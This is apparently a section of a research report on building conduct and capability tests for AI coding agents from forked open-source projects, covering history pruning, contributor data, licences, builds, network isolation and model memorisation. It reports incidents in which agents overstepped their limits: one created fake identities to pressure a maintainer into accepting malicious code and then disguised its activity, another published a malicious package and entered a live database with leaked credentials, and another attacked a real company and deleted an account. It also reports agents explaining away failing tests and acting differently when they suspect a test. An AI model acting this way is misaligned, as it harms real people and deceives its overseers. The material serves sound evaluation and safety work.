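Gui distinguishes honest behavior from a breach by what the agent is looking for. Browsing the full history with a routine command counts as honest, even if it reveals later commits, and so does writing a fix that the model remembers from training. Deliberately looking for the upstream fix in later commits is a mild breach. Gui treats recovering deleted commits from Git's storage as more serious, and searching the rest of the disk as the most serious.

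This is a sensible scale, but it requires a judgement about purpose, and the same command can serve different purposes. In one version of their test, Gupta and colleagues required agents to read a file's history before editing it and to search all branches for the relevant names. An agent that found the fix this way was following its instructions. Under these instructions, with the future history in place, Qwen3.6 27B solved 66.81% of the tasks, compared with 49.68% under its usual instructions without that history.

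Testers can avoid much of this ambiguity by stating a rule. If the user asks the agent to work out the fix without consulting later versions of the project, looking for later commits is a clear breach. But the rule may also change the agent's behaviour. Gui mentions earlier audits in which naming the forbidden sources in the prompt made agents use them less. Testers therefore have to choose between including the rule, to measure whether an agent obeys an explicit instruction, and omitting it, to measure what the agent does by default.

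Even a failed search is evidence of how an agent behaves, so testers can remove the later commits and record any attempts to find them, as Gui did. They need to read the full session record, including any reasoning the agent wrote down, because the final code looks the same whether or not the agent searched.

In the running example, past commits matter more than future ones. An agent that finds two contradictory tests has a good reason to check when each one was added and who wrote it, and that check might lead it to report the problem to the user. The agent can still do this with a pruned history. If the history is reduced to a single commit, both tests appear to have been added on the same day, and the agent loses one of the best honest ways to find out which is wrong.

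## What comes with real contributors and real dependencies?

When an agent runs `git blame` on the two contradictory tests in the Python library, it sees the names of real people and the dates of their changes. The library also depends on packages that other people maintain. These details make a fork more convincing than an invented project, but they also tie the test environment to people and software outside it.

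### What many authors leave behind

The code in a project that dozens of people have worked on for ten years is inconsistent. Two developers may have solved the same problem in different ways, years apart, because the second didn't know about the first one's code. This inconsistency is probably part of what was missing from the invented projects that Kissane and colleagues' judge found "too clean".

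An agent can also work out who is responsible for what. `git shortlog` counts each author's commits. Many projects on GitHub have a CODEOWNERS file, which lists who should review changes to particular directories. Commit messages in the Linux kernel often end with lines such as "Reviewed-by", with a name and email address. An agent might learn from these that one developer wrote most of the library's numerical code until 2021 and someone else then took over.

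When an environment tests an agent's conduct, real contributors give the agent someone to refer a problem to, such as the developer who usually reviews a file that contains a contradictory test.

### Real people in the metadata

Cloning a project copies the name and email address in every commit. Names also appear in commit messages, contributor lists, copyright notices and comments such as "TODO(anna)". EU data protection law treats these names and addresses as personal data even though they are public.

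An agent with email or internet access may try to contact the project's real contributors, often for good reasons. A careful colleague might write to the author of a contradictory test, but here the developer listed as its author would receive a question about a test they never wrote.

*Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a much worse case that occurred in July 2026. AISI was testing whether agents could break into a simulated network, and had allowed internet access so they could download tools. One agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers (the people who decide which changes to accept), created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity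 to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. The task was hard, and a faulty prompt made it look impossible in some runs, so an ordinary bug fix is much less likely to lead to similar actions. The test did not use a fork, and the agent had to look up the maintainers. A fork would have supplied their names and addresses, along with years of evidence about who approves what.

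Closing the network stops an agent from contacting people, but a test can still harm real contributors' reputations. Suppose testers plant a function that steals passwords and list a real maintainer as its author, because a familiar name makes the commit more believable, and the agent reports that she sabotaged the project. If the testers publish the transcript, anyone who searches for her name may find the accusation, and future models may learn it in training.

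Testers have three main options:

- **Keep the real names.** This takes no work and preserves the upstream commit hashes, as well as the cryptographic signatures that some developers add to their commits. It is the most credible option for history that the testers haven't changed.
- **Replace everyone consistently.** Each person gets one invented name throughout, so the patterns of ownership and review survive. The replacement has to reach every file and message, because a commit by "Maria" that a later message credits to "Anna" gives it away. It also changes the hashes and breaks the signatures. The tool `git filter-repo` can update old hashes that commit messages mention, but not those in changelogs or code comments.
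- **Add fictional newcomers.** The old history stays as it is, and invented people get the blame for whatever the testers add. Projects often receive a first commit from a stranger, so a new name isn't suspicious in itself. It is less believable on a change that needs authority, such as replacing the keys used to sign releases.

Replacing names gives limited privacy, because anyone can search for a line of the code and find the upstream author. The new names can also look wrong to a model whose training data identified the project's founder. If the environment uses newcomers instead, the agent may trust a stranger's test less than a maintainer's, which would distort an evaluation of how it handles a trusted colleague's mistake.

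Most tests probably work best with real names on the untouched history, fictional names on everything planted, and no connection to the outside. Testers who publish transcripts can remove the real names first.

### What the licences require

An open-source licence lets testers modify a project without asking its authors, but it sets conditions. These are the main ones for source code in four common licences:

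| Licence | What someone who passes on a modified copy must do |
|---|---|
| MIT | Include the copyright notice and the licence text |
| BSD (three-clause) | The same, and not use contributors' names to promote the result without permission |
| Apache 2.0 | Include the licence, keep existing notices, and mark each changed file with a prominent notice of the change |
| GPL 3.0 | State prominently that the work is modified, with a date, and license the whole work under the GPL |

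Testers who keep a fork to themselves have little to do beyond leaving the licence files in place. The GPL explicitly lets people make and run modified copies without conditions, as long as they don't pass the copies on and their licence remains in force. If testers publish the fork as part of a benchmark, the licence's conditions on distribution apply. A published container image (a packaged copy of a test environment) also contains the project's dependencies, so their licences apply too.

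The Apache condition is a problem for a planted element, because a notice at the top of the changed file would show the agent where to look. Testers can put the notices in the published version and have a setup script remove them before the agent starts. This should comply, since the condition concerns distribution, but testers may want legal advice. Replacing contributors' names can also conflict with the MIT, BSD and Apache licences, which require copyright notices to stay, because those notices may include the names.

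Some of these complications don't arise in large collections that include only projects with permissive licences, which set few conditions. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) is one such collection, with more than 21,000 Python tasks for training and testing coding agents.

### Why an old commit may no longer build

Most projects depend on packages that a tool downloads from a registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python. Developers can allow a range of versions, such as 1.16 or later, or *pin* a dependency to one exact version. A *lock file* records the exact version of every package, including dependencies of dependencies.

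If a project doesn't pin its dependency versions, installing the same commit can give different versions from one year to the next. Suppose a Python library's base commit dates from 2019 and accepts any recent version of NumPy, a package for numerical work. The code uses the name `np.float`, which NumPy removed in 2022. A fresh installation now picks a newer NumPy, so the tests fail even though the library's code hasn't changed. Pinning an older NumPy helps only if the package registry still has it and it works with the installed version of Python.

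Badertdinov and colleagues automated the search for a working installation. They grouped tasks by project version and used the latest base commit in each group, because later commits often include fixes to the setup. A language model read files such as the README and wrote up to three installation recipes, which it could revise after seeing the errors. This produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of the projects. They then recorded the exact version of every package so they could recreate the installation later.

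The follow-up, *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026), covered 20 programming languages and used an agent that could run commands and react to the results. The agent had one attempt at each of 21,692 projects and succeeded on about 20% of them. The earlier method dealt only with Python and had several attempts per project, so this result doesn't mean that the agent was worse.

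They compared the two approaches directly on 103 projects for which people had already written working instructions. The fixed procedure succeeded 12.1% of the time with one attempt and 15.7% with ten. The best agent went from 27.1% to 62.7%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, ten would have been enough for

$$1 - (1 - 0.271)^{10} \approx 96\%$$

of the projects. The shortfall suggests that some projects are hard to install however often an agent tries. The causes of failure included incompatible compilers or language versions, missing system libraries, and packages in private registries that require a password. The agent used Qwen3-Coder, an open model from 2025, so current agents would probably do better, but no model can install a package it has no permission to download.

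Despite these failure rates, a single fork takes little money, time or storage. The setup agent cost about 9 cents per project, and the average build took 2.71 minutes. The 32,079 finished environments occupied 26.36 TiB, or less than 1 GiB each on average. But the pipeline handled only projects that fit in one container, so these figures exclude systems that need separate databases or message queues.

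A project can install successfully and still have unreliable tests. The researchers ran each task three times and discarded 970 of the remaining 33,049 because the results changed. Unreliable tests make an agent's dishonesty harder to identify. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5 explained away a failure in 10.5% of the training episodes that researchers had flagged for biased reasoning, for example by dismissing a failing test as an unrelated glitch. In a fork, that excuse will sometimes be true. Testers should therefore run the untouched project's tests several times to learn which failures were there before the agent started.

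### The burden of large and unusual projects

The work varies widely between projects. The final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a capability test, used 24 projects. According to Zhang and colleagues, these ranged from 16,000 lines of code in libexif, which reads photo metadata, to 4.9 million in the network analyser Wireshark. Builds took from 16 to 492 seconds.

Wireshark also had 47 test programs for feeding generated inputs to different parts of its code. Each took about 20.9 GB when compiled, so the full set needed about 1 TB. Two teams that had been competitive early on fell behind at around this point. Zhang and colleagues think disk space was probably the trigger, but the surviving records aren't enough to confirm it. The winning team's system allowed 30 minutes for each flaw, and in one case building Wireshark took most of that time. One of the system's repair agents could fix the same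 flaw under laboratory conditions.

Small departures from the usual setup caused failures too. One challenge based on the image library libavif used a different testing framework from the one the competing systems were designed for. The PDF library pdfbox came with its own copy of a testing tool, which overrode the copy the systems had installed.

The organisers had already tried to reduce this burden. In the semifinal they adapted each project separately, which took a lot of engineering. For the final they used projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously testing open-source software, which has build instructions for each project. Testers who need only one fork can avoid similar work by choosing a project with a maintained build recipe. They will also need enough disk space for the agent to rebuild it.

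### Cutting off the network

Real projects contain many references to live servers and websites. Installation scripts download packages, some tests call outside servers, and issues link to discussions on other sites. SWE-rebench V2 (Badertdinov et al.) labels the tasks that depend on such links, because a page may have changed, require a login or be inaccessible to the agent.

In a capability test, organisers can block most internet access. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *ATLANTIS* that the AI Cyber Challenge allowed no internet access during its rounds except to approved language models and resources for building the competing systems. Blocking access is riskier in a test of conduct, because an agent may become suspicious if it follows the project's instructions to install from PyPI and can't connect.

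A good solution is to give the agent a plausible and true explanation. Many companies run build machines without internet access, and the system prompt can state that this is one of them. Testers can install everything in the lock file beforehand and provide a folder of other common packages. A proxy that fetches packages on demand is more convenient but could give the agent a way to reach the internet. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models restricted to such a proxy during a test had reached the internet through a flaw in the proxy's software.

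Testers could also simulate parts of the internet, but models can examine a network closely. Anthropic describes an internal research model that checked a security certificate against its publicly known fingerprint, looked for a well-known public storage site and judged one reply too fast to have come from a distant server. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet, but it was on the real internet. When the researchers replayed this part of the session, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

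The prompt had told the model that it had no internet access, which gave it a reason to doubt what it saw. An agent doing ordinary work in a fork might be less suspicious. But a real internet connection doesn't guarantee that a model will believe it is real.

### What a wrongly connected test can do

That model was involved in one of four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026. All four occurred in capability tests in which a model had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's systems. The same outside partner had built all four tests, and none was a fork. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

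Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in the most serious case, Mythos 5 found a setup guide listing a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. The model published a malicious package under that name, expecting the fictional company to install it. Instead, 15 outside systems did, all probably belonging to security companies that scan new packages. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

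In another test, the fictional company had almost the same name as a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 found the real company online and attacked it. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded user data and deleted an account.

Both cases began with an invented name that matched, or could later match, something outside the test. In a fork, most names already refer to something real. The project's addresses lead to its actual servers, and old commits may contain working passwords that a developer saved by mistake. Badertdinov and colleagues scan for leaked credentials before publishing their tasks, and anyone preparing a fork should do the same. Testers who invent a package name or web address can check that nobody owns it and register it themselves. Addresses ending in `.test` or `.example` are safer because nobody can register them, but they look like part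 of a test.

Better evidence that a system is real may not make an agent more careful. Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package, and changed what it had just seen. When it saw signs of a real network, it noted that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of them. When a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, it no longer used the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

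Suspecting a test can make a model behave worse as well as better. In 150 simulated versions of the task, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. In all of those runs, it believed that at least part of the situation was fake. The simulation was designed to provoke harmful behaviour, so the rate means little for ordinary work.

Instructions are not enough to contain an agent. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. Having an honest way to stop helped the internal research model more. Its target had shut down partway through the task, and when it had a command to end an impossible task without penalty, it always used the command within four turns of discovering the shutdown. GPT-5 showed a similar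 pattern in ImpossibleBench when it could flag a task and stop.

Anthropic thinks checking every possible route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs live would have helped catch the problem sooner. AISI has decided that its testers must now justify internet access rather than get it by default. A fork will rarely need it, since testers can put the code, history and packages into the test environment before the agent starts.

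## Do models recognise the project, and does it matter?

Testers can block network access and prune the project's history, but an agent still has whatever its model learned in training, which usually includes a lot of public code. *Recognisability* is how readily a model identifies a project, or parts of it, from that training. It is high for popular projects. Some models can name the file that contains a bug without seeing any code, and a few can write out the developers' fix. Recognising a project raises scores in capability tests, but nobody appears to have measured how it affects an agent's conduct.

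### What models remember when questioned

The simplest way to find out what a model remembers is to question it. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had each task's description, gold patch and tests, and up to 15 turns per task. It could vary its prompts and write the start of the other model's reply. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away.

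One task came from Django, a framework for building websites. Django's login function queried the database even when it had no username. Given the task's ID and part of a sentence about the username, GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and wrote the exact condition that the fix added. That condition also checks for a missing password, which the hint had not mentioned. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch (the task's reference solution), although GPT-5.2 put the condition a few lines too early.

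On an Astropy task, Opus 4.5 named the file and method, reproduced the four lines of code that the fix removed, and quoted the comment above them word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix for a Django task from little more than its ID.

OpenAI published these as examples and gave no overall rate. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated a rate for a different set of models. Human experts split each issue into pieces, from broad to specific, and revealed them to the model one round at a time. The model had the task's ID but no code. After each reply, the experts looked for correct details that the prompt had not supplied.

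Every model showed clear recall on more than 65% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and recalled part of the patch or its tests on more than 18%. The 65% seems to include tasks where a model recalled only an affected file or function, which is weaker evidence because a knowledgeable developer could sometimes guess it.

An earlier study, *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025), gave ten models an issue and the project's name and asked which file needed to change. The models had no access to the code or a list of files.

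| Where the issues came from | How often models named a correct file |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% |
| The rest of SWE-bench | 57–71% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same 12 projects | 50–68% |
| Other popular Python projects | At most 53% |

Accuracy was lower on newer issues from the same projects, which suggests that the models had learned some of the benchmark's specific tasks. It was lower still on other popular projects, so the models may also have known the benchmark's 12 projects unusually well. The pattern remained when Liang and colleagues excluded issues that mentioned a file path or an import.

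A fork with a newly written task is closer to the last two rows. Even in those rows, the best models named the right file about half the time or more. Some of their correct answers were probably informed guesses, since developers tend to give files descriptive names.

Liang and colleagues also gave models the code just before each change in the fix and asked them to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the tasks, compared with 12.1% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many of these passages are probably short, since the fixes are short.

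### Do models use these memories in ordinary work?

A model that can recite code when asked may not rely on it when doing a task. Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *E2E-SWE*. They asked 13 models to build 186 complete projects from written specifications. Each agent started with an empty folder and no internet access. The specifications described real public projects, so the researchers could check how much of the original code reappeared.

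They cut both versions into overlapping runs of 12 tokens (words, symbols and other small pieces of code). If $G$ is the collection of runs in the agent's code and $R$ the collection in the original, the overlap is

$$c = \frac{|G \cap R|}{|G|}$$

A value of 75% means that three quarters of the runs in the agent's code also appear in the original. Standard ways of writing something will produce some matches, but long stretches of identical code are hard to explain without memory. These are the results for some of the models:

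| Model | Highest overlap on any task | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.5% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.9% | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.4% | 0 | 0 |

Models differ a lot, even within one family. Opus 4.6 never went above 33.3%, while Opus 4.8 went above 50% on 24 tasks, so a result from one model is weak evidence about its successor. Not all the projects were famous. Half had fewer than about 780 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks), although the ones that models copied may have been better known than the rest.

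Copying did not guarantee a working project. For the three models that copied most, Ding and colleagues compared solve rates on tasks with more than 50% overlap and on the remaining tasks. Opus 5's solve rate was 9.6 percentage points higher on the high-overlap tasks and Opus 4.8's was 5.3 points higher, but Fable 5's was slightly lower.

*Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 was recalling bug fixes from memory by having it solve each of nine SWE-bench Verified tasks in five separate sessions. The theory was that recalled answers would be the same each time, while reasoned ones would vary. Two of the tasks were the Django tasks from OpenAI's examples. On both, all five answers were identical and arrived within six seconds, with no visible reasoning. The patches fitted the project's files and passed the tests, although the model had not been shown the code.

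On the Astropy task, however, Opus 4.6 analysed the problem first and gave varied answers, even though Opus 4.5 had quoted the relevant code when OpenAI questioned it. The two are different models, but this suggests that questioning a model can reveal memorised code that it doesn't use when it works normally. Nine tasks are too few to say how common either pattern is. Short fixes also leave little room for variety, and the description of one of the Django tasks includes the new code pattern.

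### What happens when familiar names disappear

If remembering a project helps an agent, disguising the project should make the agent do worse. Chen and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified with four kinds of disguise. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's files, classes and functions, reordered the definitions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behaviour.

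A translator between the agent and the project did the renaming. Django's `QuerySet`, which represents a set of database records, might appear to the agent as `LedgerSuite`. When the agent used the new name in a command, the translator changed it back before the command ran. Names from Python itself and from outside packages stayed the same.

The table gives the change in the percentage of tasks solved:

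| Disguise | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded issue | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| New names | −7.4 | −6.4 | −6.0 |
| Reordered definitions | −1.6 | −3.4 | −0.8 |
| Rewritten code near the bug | −1.2 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| All four | −8.4 | −11.2 | −6.0 |

A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, lost 14.4 points with all four changes, but the researchers ran it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall. Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash spent more than 80% of their extra actions exploring the project. In one Django task, the agent went straight to the right file in the original version and finished in 37 actions, but took 217 to produce the same patch in the disguised version.

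The drop could also have occurred because renaming made the project harder to understand, even for a model that had never seen it. Names carry meaning, and `LedgerSuite` is a misleading name for a set of database records.

To check this, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks that were newer than the model. It solved 19 tasks (17.27%) with the disguise and 19 without it. This supports the memory explanation, but not strongly. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise had reduced the same model's successes by about a quarter. A similar reduction here would be only four or five tasks, which random variation could easily hide.

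The tasks behind this result were new, but some of the projects were old and widely used, and the model probably knew them. If the result holds up, knowing a project would raise an agent's score much less than knowing the particular task, which is good news for testers who write their own tasks.

### Studies that found less memory

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) found no clear sign of copied solutions in another capability test built on real projects. It measured the overlap between successful solutions and the developers' own changes by dividing the number of added lines they shared by the number of distinct added lines across both. The average overlap was 0.51 for Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4 when the task was to reorganise code, and between 0.08 and 0.11 when it was to write tests.

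Several differences could explain this. Experts had written new task descriptions, and the benchmark used only projects with copyleft licences, such as the GPL, on the theory that companies are less likely to train on them. The choice of models probably mattered too, since Opus 4.6 and the GPT models also copied little in E2E-SWE.

Averages can also hide a few copied solutions among many original ones. Raghavendra and colleagues say that their check doesn't rule out contamination. OpenAI's probe gave a similar result for SWE-Bench Pro. It found some recall, but less than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model produced a complete gold patch.

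It is unclear whether testers can use a project's stars to predict whether a model will recognise it. *The Recall Trap* (Adkins and Trapaidze, 2026) found almost no correlation (about +0.12) between a project's popularity and how much a model gained from a particular way of selecting code excerpts. That gain is only an indirect check for memory. All the projects were also popular Python ones, and Adkins and Trapaidze note that some contamination could be common to all of them, so the result provides very little evidence about whether a model would recognise a project with 50 stars.

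### Recalling the answer

Recognition can affect a test in at least four ways: the model may recall the answer, recognise the benchmark, work out the copy's date, or notice that a planted element differs from the code it remembers. Almost all the evidence above is about recalling the answer.

Recall inflates the score in a capability test, but its effect in a propensity test depends on what the scenario is designed to do. A contradictory test like the one in the Python library has no honest fix to remember. Other scenarios use a hard problem to tempt the agent into a shortcut. An agent that already knows the fix doesn't need the shortcut, so the testers may record good behaviour when there was no real temptation.

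Recall can also leave testers with less visible reasoning to examine. In Song's two Django tasks, the model went straight to the patch without showing any reasoning. A memorised task is therefore a poor choice for a scenario that depends on reading why the agent did something.

### Recognising the benchmark

A model might recognise a particular Django issue as a benchmark task, as well as recognising Django itself. Models have the knowledge to do this. Gemini 3 Flash could recite details of a task's description when given the task's ID, and the models Liang and colleagues tested did best on the most widely used subset of SWE-bench.

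But these studies don't show how often an agent makes the connection while it works. OpenAI and Chen and colleagues both gave the models task IDs, and one of OpenAI's prompts also named the benchmark. An agent in a fork normally sees neither. The evidence of unprompted recognition comes from individual transcripts. While working on a Django task, GPT-5.2 wrote "Hidden tests will check new behavior", which is true of SWE-bench but rarely of ordinary work. The agent in Gui's study that identified a benchmark setup inferred it from a temporary folder, not from the issue.

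Agents in ImpossibleBench could in principle recognise the original SWE-bench tasks. Writing a new task for the same project avoids this.

### Dating the snapshot

GPT-5.2's remark came from a task whose tests required a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model recalled from Django's release notes that the parameter was added in about version 4.1. It then looked at the copy and reasoned, "Since this is 4.1 dev 2022, the code might be before introduction". OpenAI reports this as a sign of contamination. It also shows a model working out where a copy sits in a project's history and what the developers did next.

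No study here measured how often agents rely on memory of later versions of software. Such memory can mislead an agent as well as help it. *BeyondSWE* (2026) describes an agent working on a project tied to old versions of Django. The agent assumed a newer version without checking and used a pattern that didn't fit the code.

Whether an old date looks suspicious depends on the task. Many companies run old releases for years, so a request to fix something in one is unremarkable. Developing an unreleased version of Django 4.1 in 2026 is much stranger, especially if the computer's clock shows today's date. Using an official release as the base commit, and giving a reason for staying on it, would make an old copy more believable.

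### Noticing the planted element

Recognition matters most for a fork, because the planted element is the only part that was never in the original project. If Opus 4.5 can quote a comment from Astropy word for word, it might notice that someone has changed the line below it.

No direct test of this was known by early December 2026. In the closest study, *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents copy security flaws, using 20 tasks built from five real C and C++ projects. In each task, the agent had to fill in missing code where developers had once made a memory-safety mistake. The researchers prepared two versions of each project, one with similar code elsewhere that followed a safe pattern and one where that code followed an unsafe pattern. They made one of the two versions by editing the original by hand.

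All five models wrote less secure code in the unsafe version, by an average of 35.4 percentage points. When the researchers asked three of the models to explain their flawed code, about three quarters of the explanations were that the model had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. Agents seem to rely on a project's existing code even when following it leads to a flaw that they can often identify on review.

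Sun and colleagues also looked for signs that the models remembered the original code. GLM 5.3 wrote that it did in 64.0% of its reasoning traces, but its code was also less secure in the unsafe version. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the original source in half of its runs and failed only because it had no network access.

This is weak evidence that planted elements go unnoticed. The researchers did not ask whether the agents had spotted the edits, and an agent could notice an edit and still follow it. In some pairs the unsafe version was the original, so there was nothing odd about the unsafe code to notice. Sun and colleagues also point out that the models' memories are hard to judge because nobody knows which version of the code they remember.

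That last difficulty affects the models too. A popular project's code changes constantly, so a line that differs from what a model remembers could come from another version. The model's memory is also imprecise, as GPT-5.2's misplaced condition shows. A model might therefore notice a change without finding it suspicious.

The kind of planted element probably matters too. If the testers change a well-known upstream test to expect 5 instead of 4, the new value conflicts with a specific detail the model may have memorised. If they add a new test, the model would have to recall that upstream had no such test, which seems much harder.

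### An experiment that would settle it

The experiment needs to make memory the only clue. It could work like this:

1. Take many functions from a popular project, give the model the first half of each and ask for the rest. Sort them into functions that it completes word for word and similar ones that it can't complete.
2. Change one detail, such as a default value, in half of the functions in each group. Adjust the tests, documentation and history to agree with the change, and remove any other copies of the code.
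3. Give the agent ordinary work that requires it to read one of the functions.
4. Record whether it remarks on the detail, checks the history of that line or looks for an upstream copy.
5. Afterwards, in a separate branch of the conversation, give it ten lines from the function and ask which one differs from upstream.

The result to look at is

$$D = (n_{rc} - n_{ru}) - (n_{fc} - n_{fu})$$

where $n$ is the proportion of runs in which the agent notices something. The letters $r$ and $f$ stand for remembered and forgotten functions, and $c$ and $u$ for changed and unchanged ones. The subtraction matters because an agent will sometimes question perfectly normal code, and some changes look odd whether or not the agent remembers the original. If $D$ is clearly above zero, memory is helping the agent notice.

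With 200 runs in each of the four groups and rates of around 10%, $D$ would have a standard error of about 4 points, so the experiment could reliably detect an effect of about 12 points. The runs would need to cover many different functions, because repeated runs on the same one tend to give similar results.

The direct question at the end is necessary because agents differ greatly in what they mention. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gave two agents instructions that conflicted with a project's existing code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, while Codex CLI did so in 2 of 80. Codex CLI rewrote the existing code in 20 runs, so its silence can't always mean it missed the conflict. Testers who relied on remarks alone could wrongly conclude that a quiet agent suspected nothing.

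The experiment should also include some real changes that upstream developers made after the model's training ended. Like the planted changes, these differ from what the model remembers. If an agent reacts to both kinds in the same way, it has noticed that the code is different without concluding that someone set a trap. Noticing a difference would be much less of a problem for a test of conduct than suspecting a trap.

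### Does recognition spoil a test of conduct?

An agent that recognises a project from a famous benchmark may decide that it is being tested and behave well for show, perhaps without saying so. It could also behave worse, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it believed that its surroundings were partly fake.

On the other hand, agents constantly work with public libraries they know. Developers use these libraries because they are well known, and an agent that recognises Django has correctly identified something it could meet in ordinary work. Tests that used only unfamiliar code would leave out a large part of real use.

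How much a clue $e$ should increase an agent's suspicion depends on how much more common it is in tests than in real work:

$$\frac{P(\text{test} \mid e)}{P(\text{real} \mid e)} = \frac{P(\text{test})}{P(\text{real})} \times \frac{P(e \mid \text{test})}{P(e \mid \text{real})}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 session in 100 is a test. If a library appears ten times as often in tests as in real work, recognising it raises the probability that the session is a test from 1% to about 9%. Now suppose the agent has the exact text of an old benchmark issue and a copy of the project from just before the fix, which hardly anyone would have together in real work. If that combination is 10,000 times as common in tests, the probability rises from 1% to about 99%.

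Models may not reason this way, but the calculation suggests that testers should worry much more about recognisable tasks than about recognisable projects. It also suggests that the agent's role matters. Far more people build websites with Django than edit Django itself, so a request to change Django's source code is a stronger clue that the agent is being tested than a request to change a website that uses it. Testers can give a reason for the request, such as that a company maintains its own modified version of Django.

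Disguising the project could easily make a propensity test less realistic. Chen and colleagues' renaming works well in a capability test, where it doesn't matter if the agent finds the names strange. But a framework that works exactly like Django and calls its `QuerySet` a `LedgerSuite` would be rarer in real work than Django itself, and an agent that recognised Django would have good reason to suspect a test. An obscure, recent or private project is harder to recognise and avoids this problem.

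Testers can check whether recognition affects behaviour by running the same scenario in several projects that the model knows well and several that it doesn't. The request and the planted element should be as similar as possible across projects, and testers should measure what the model remembers about each project instead of assuming it from the project's popularity. The realism win rate can't replace this comparison, because it doesn't measure what the agent recognised. If the agent cheats about equally often in both groups over enough runs, testers have much less reason to avoid well-known projects.

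## Which project should be forked, and what does its subject rule out?

A familiar project can still be a good choice, but a project's subject can rule it out. A library that copies files between storage services has code and tests for uploads and retries, but nothing about payroll, patients or managers. If testers want to know whether an agent will read a colleague's salary, they have to invent the salary records, the program that stores them and the company that pays the salaries. The real code then makes up only a small part of the scenario.

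The auditor in Kissane and colleagues' study could ignore a codebase that didn't suit the scenario. An agent in a fork can't.

### Three scenarios and the projects that could host them

The contradictory test from the running example fits almost anywhere, because most serious projects have tests and documentation, but some subjects suit it better than others. In SymPy, a test that expects 2 + 2 to equal 5 is wrong, and nobody would have committed it. In Arrow, a library for dates and times, the first day of the week is a matter of convention, so two developers could easily have written tests that disagree. Testers would only need to add the test, a commit that introduces it and an instruction about what takes priority.

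A test involving a leaked credential needs a project that logs in to something. The file-copying library suits this test because its own tests may need an account with each storage service, and a developer could have saved a key in a settings file. A charting library has nothing to log in to except the registry where its maintainers publish releases. Besides the key, testers need a service that accepts it, so they can see what the agent does with the access, and a task that the agent could finish more easily with the key than without it.

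The scenario can also be reversed, so that the agent exposes a key it is supposed to protect. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025), a test of conduct, gives the example of an agent that leaks a private SSH key (which gives access to a server) while setting up a server. This version suits a deployed program better than an imported library.

A test involving access to personal records needs a project that stores them, and few of the usual candidates do. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) lists the 44 projects in a benchmark called SWA-Bench. They include package managers, web servers and command-line tools, but no payroll or patient system. The closest is nbgrader, which helps teachers mark programming assignments and keeps a database of students and their marks. Better projects exist outside the benchmarks, such as OpenMRS, an open-source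 medical records system.

Even OpenMRS comes without real patient data. It supplies the tables, forms and access checks, but testers would have to generate patient records, run the application with its database, and write a rule about who may see which records. They would also have to explain why a coding agent can reach live data. Ordinary actions can cause harm. In one of Vijayvargiya and colleagues' examples, an agent exposes employees' addresses and Social Security numbers by copying files to a public folder.

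### What public code leaves out

Popular open-source software is mostly for programmers. In *What's in a GitHub Star?*, Borges and Valente (2018) classified by hand the 5,000 GitHub projects that had the most stars in January 2017. Libraries for building web pages made up 30.7%, other libraries 28.7% and tools for developers 19.4%, nearly four in five in total. The mix has probably changed since then, but the projects that coding benchmarks use still skew toward software for programmers.

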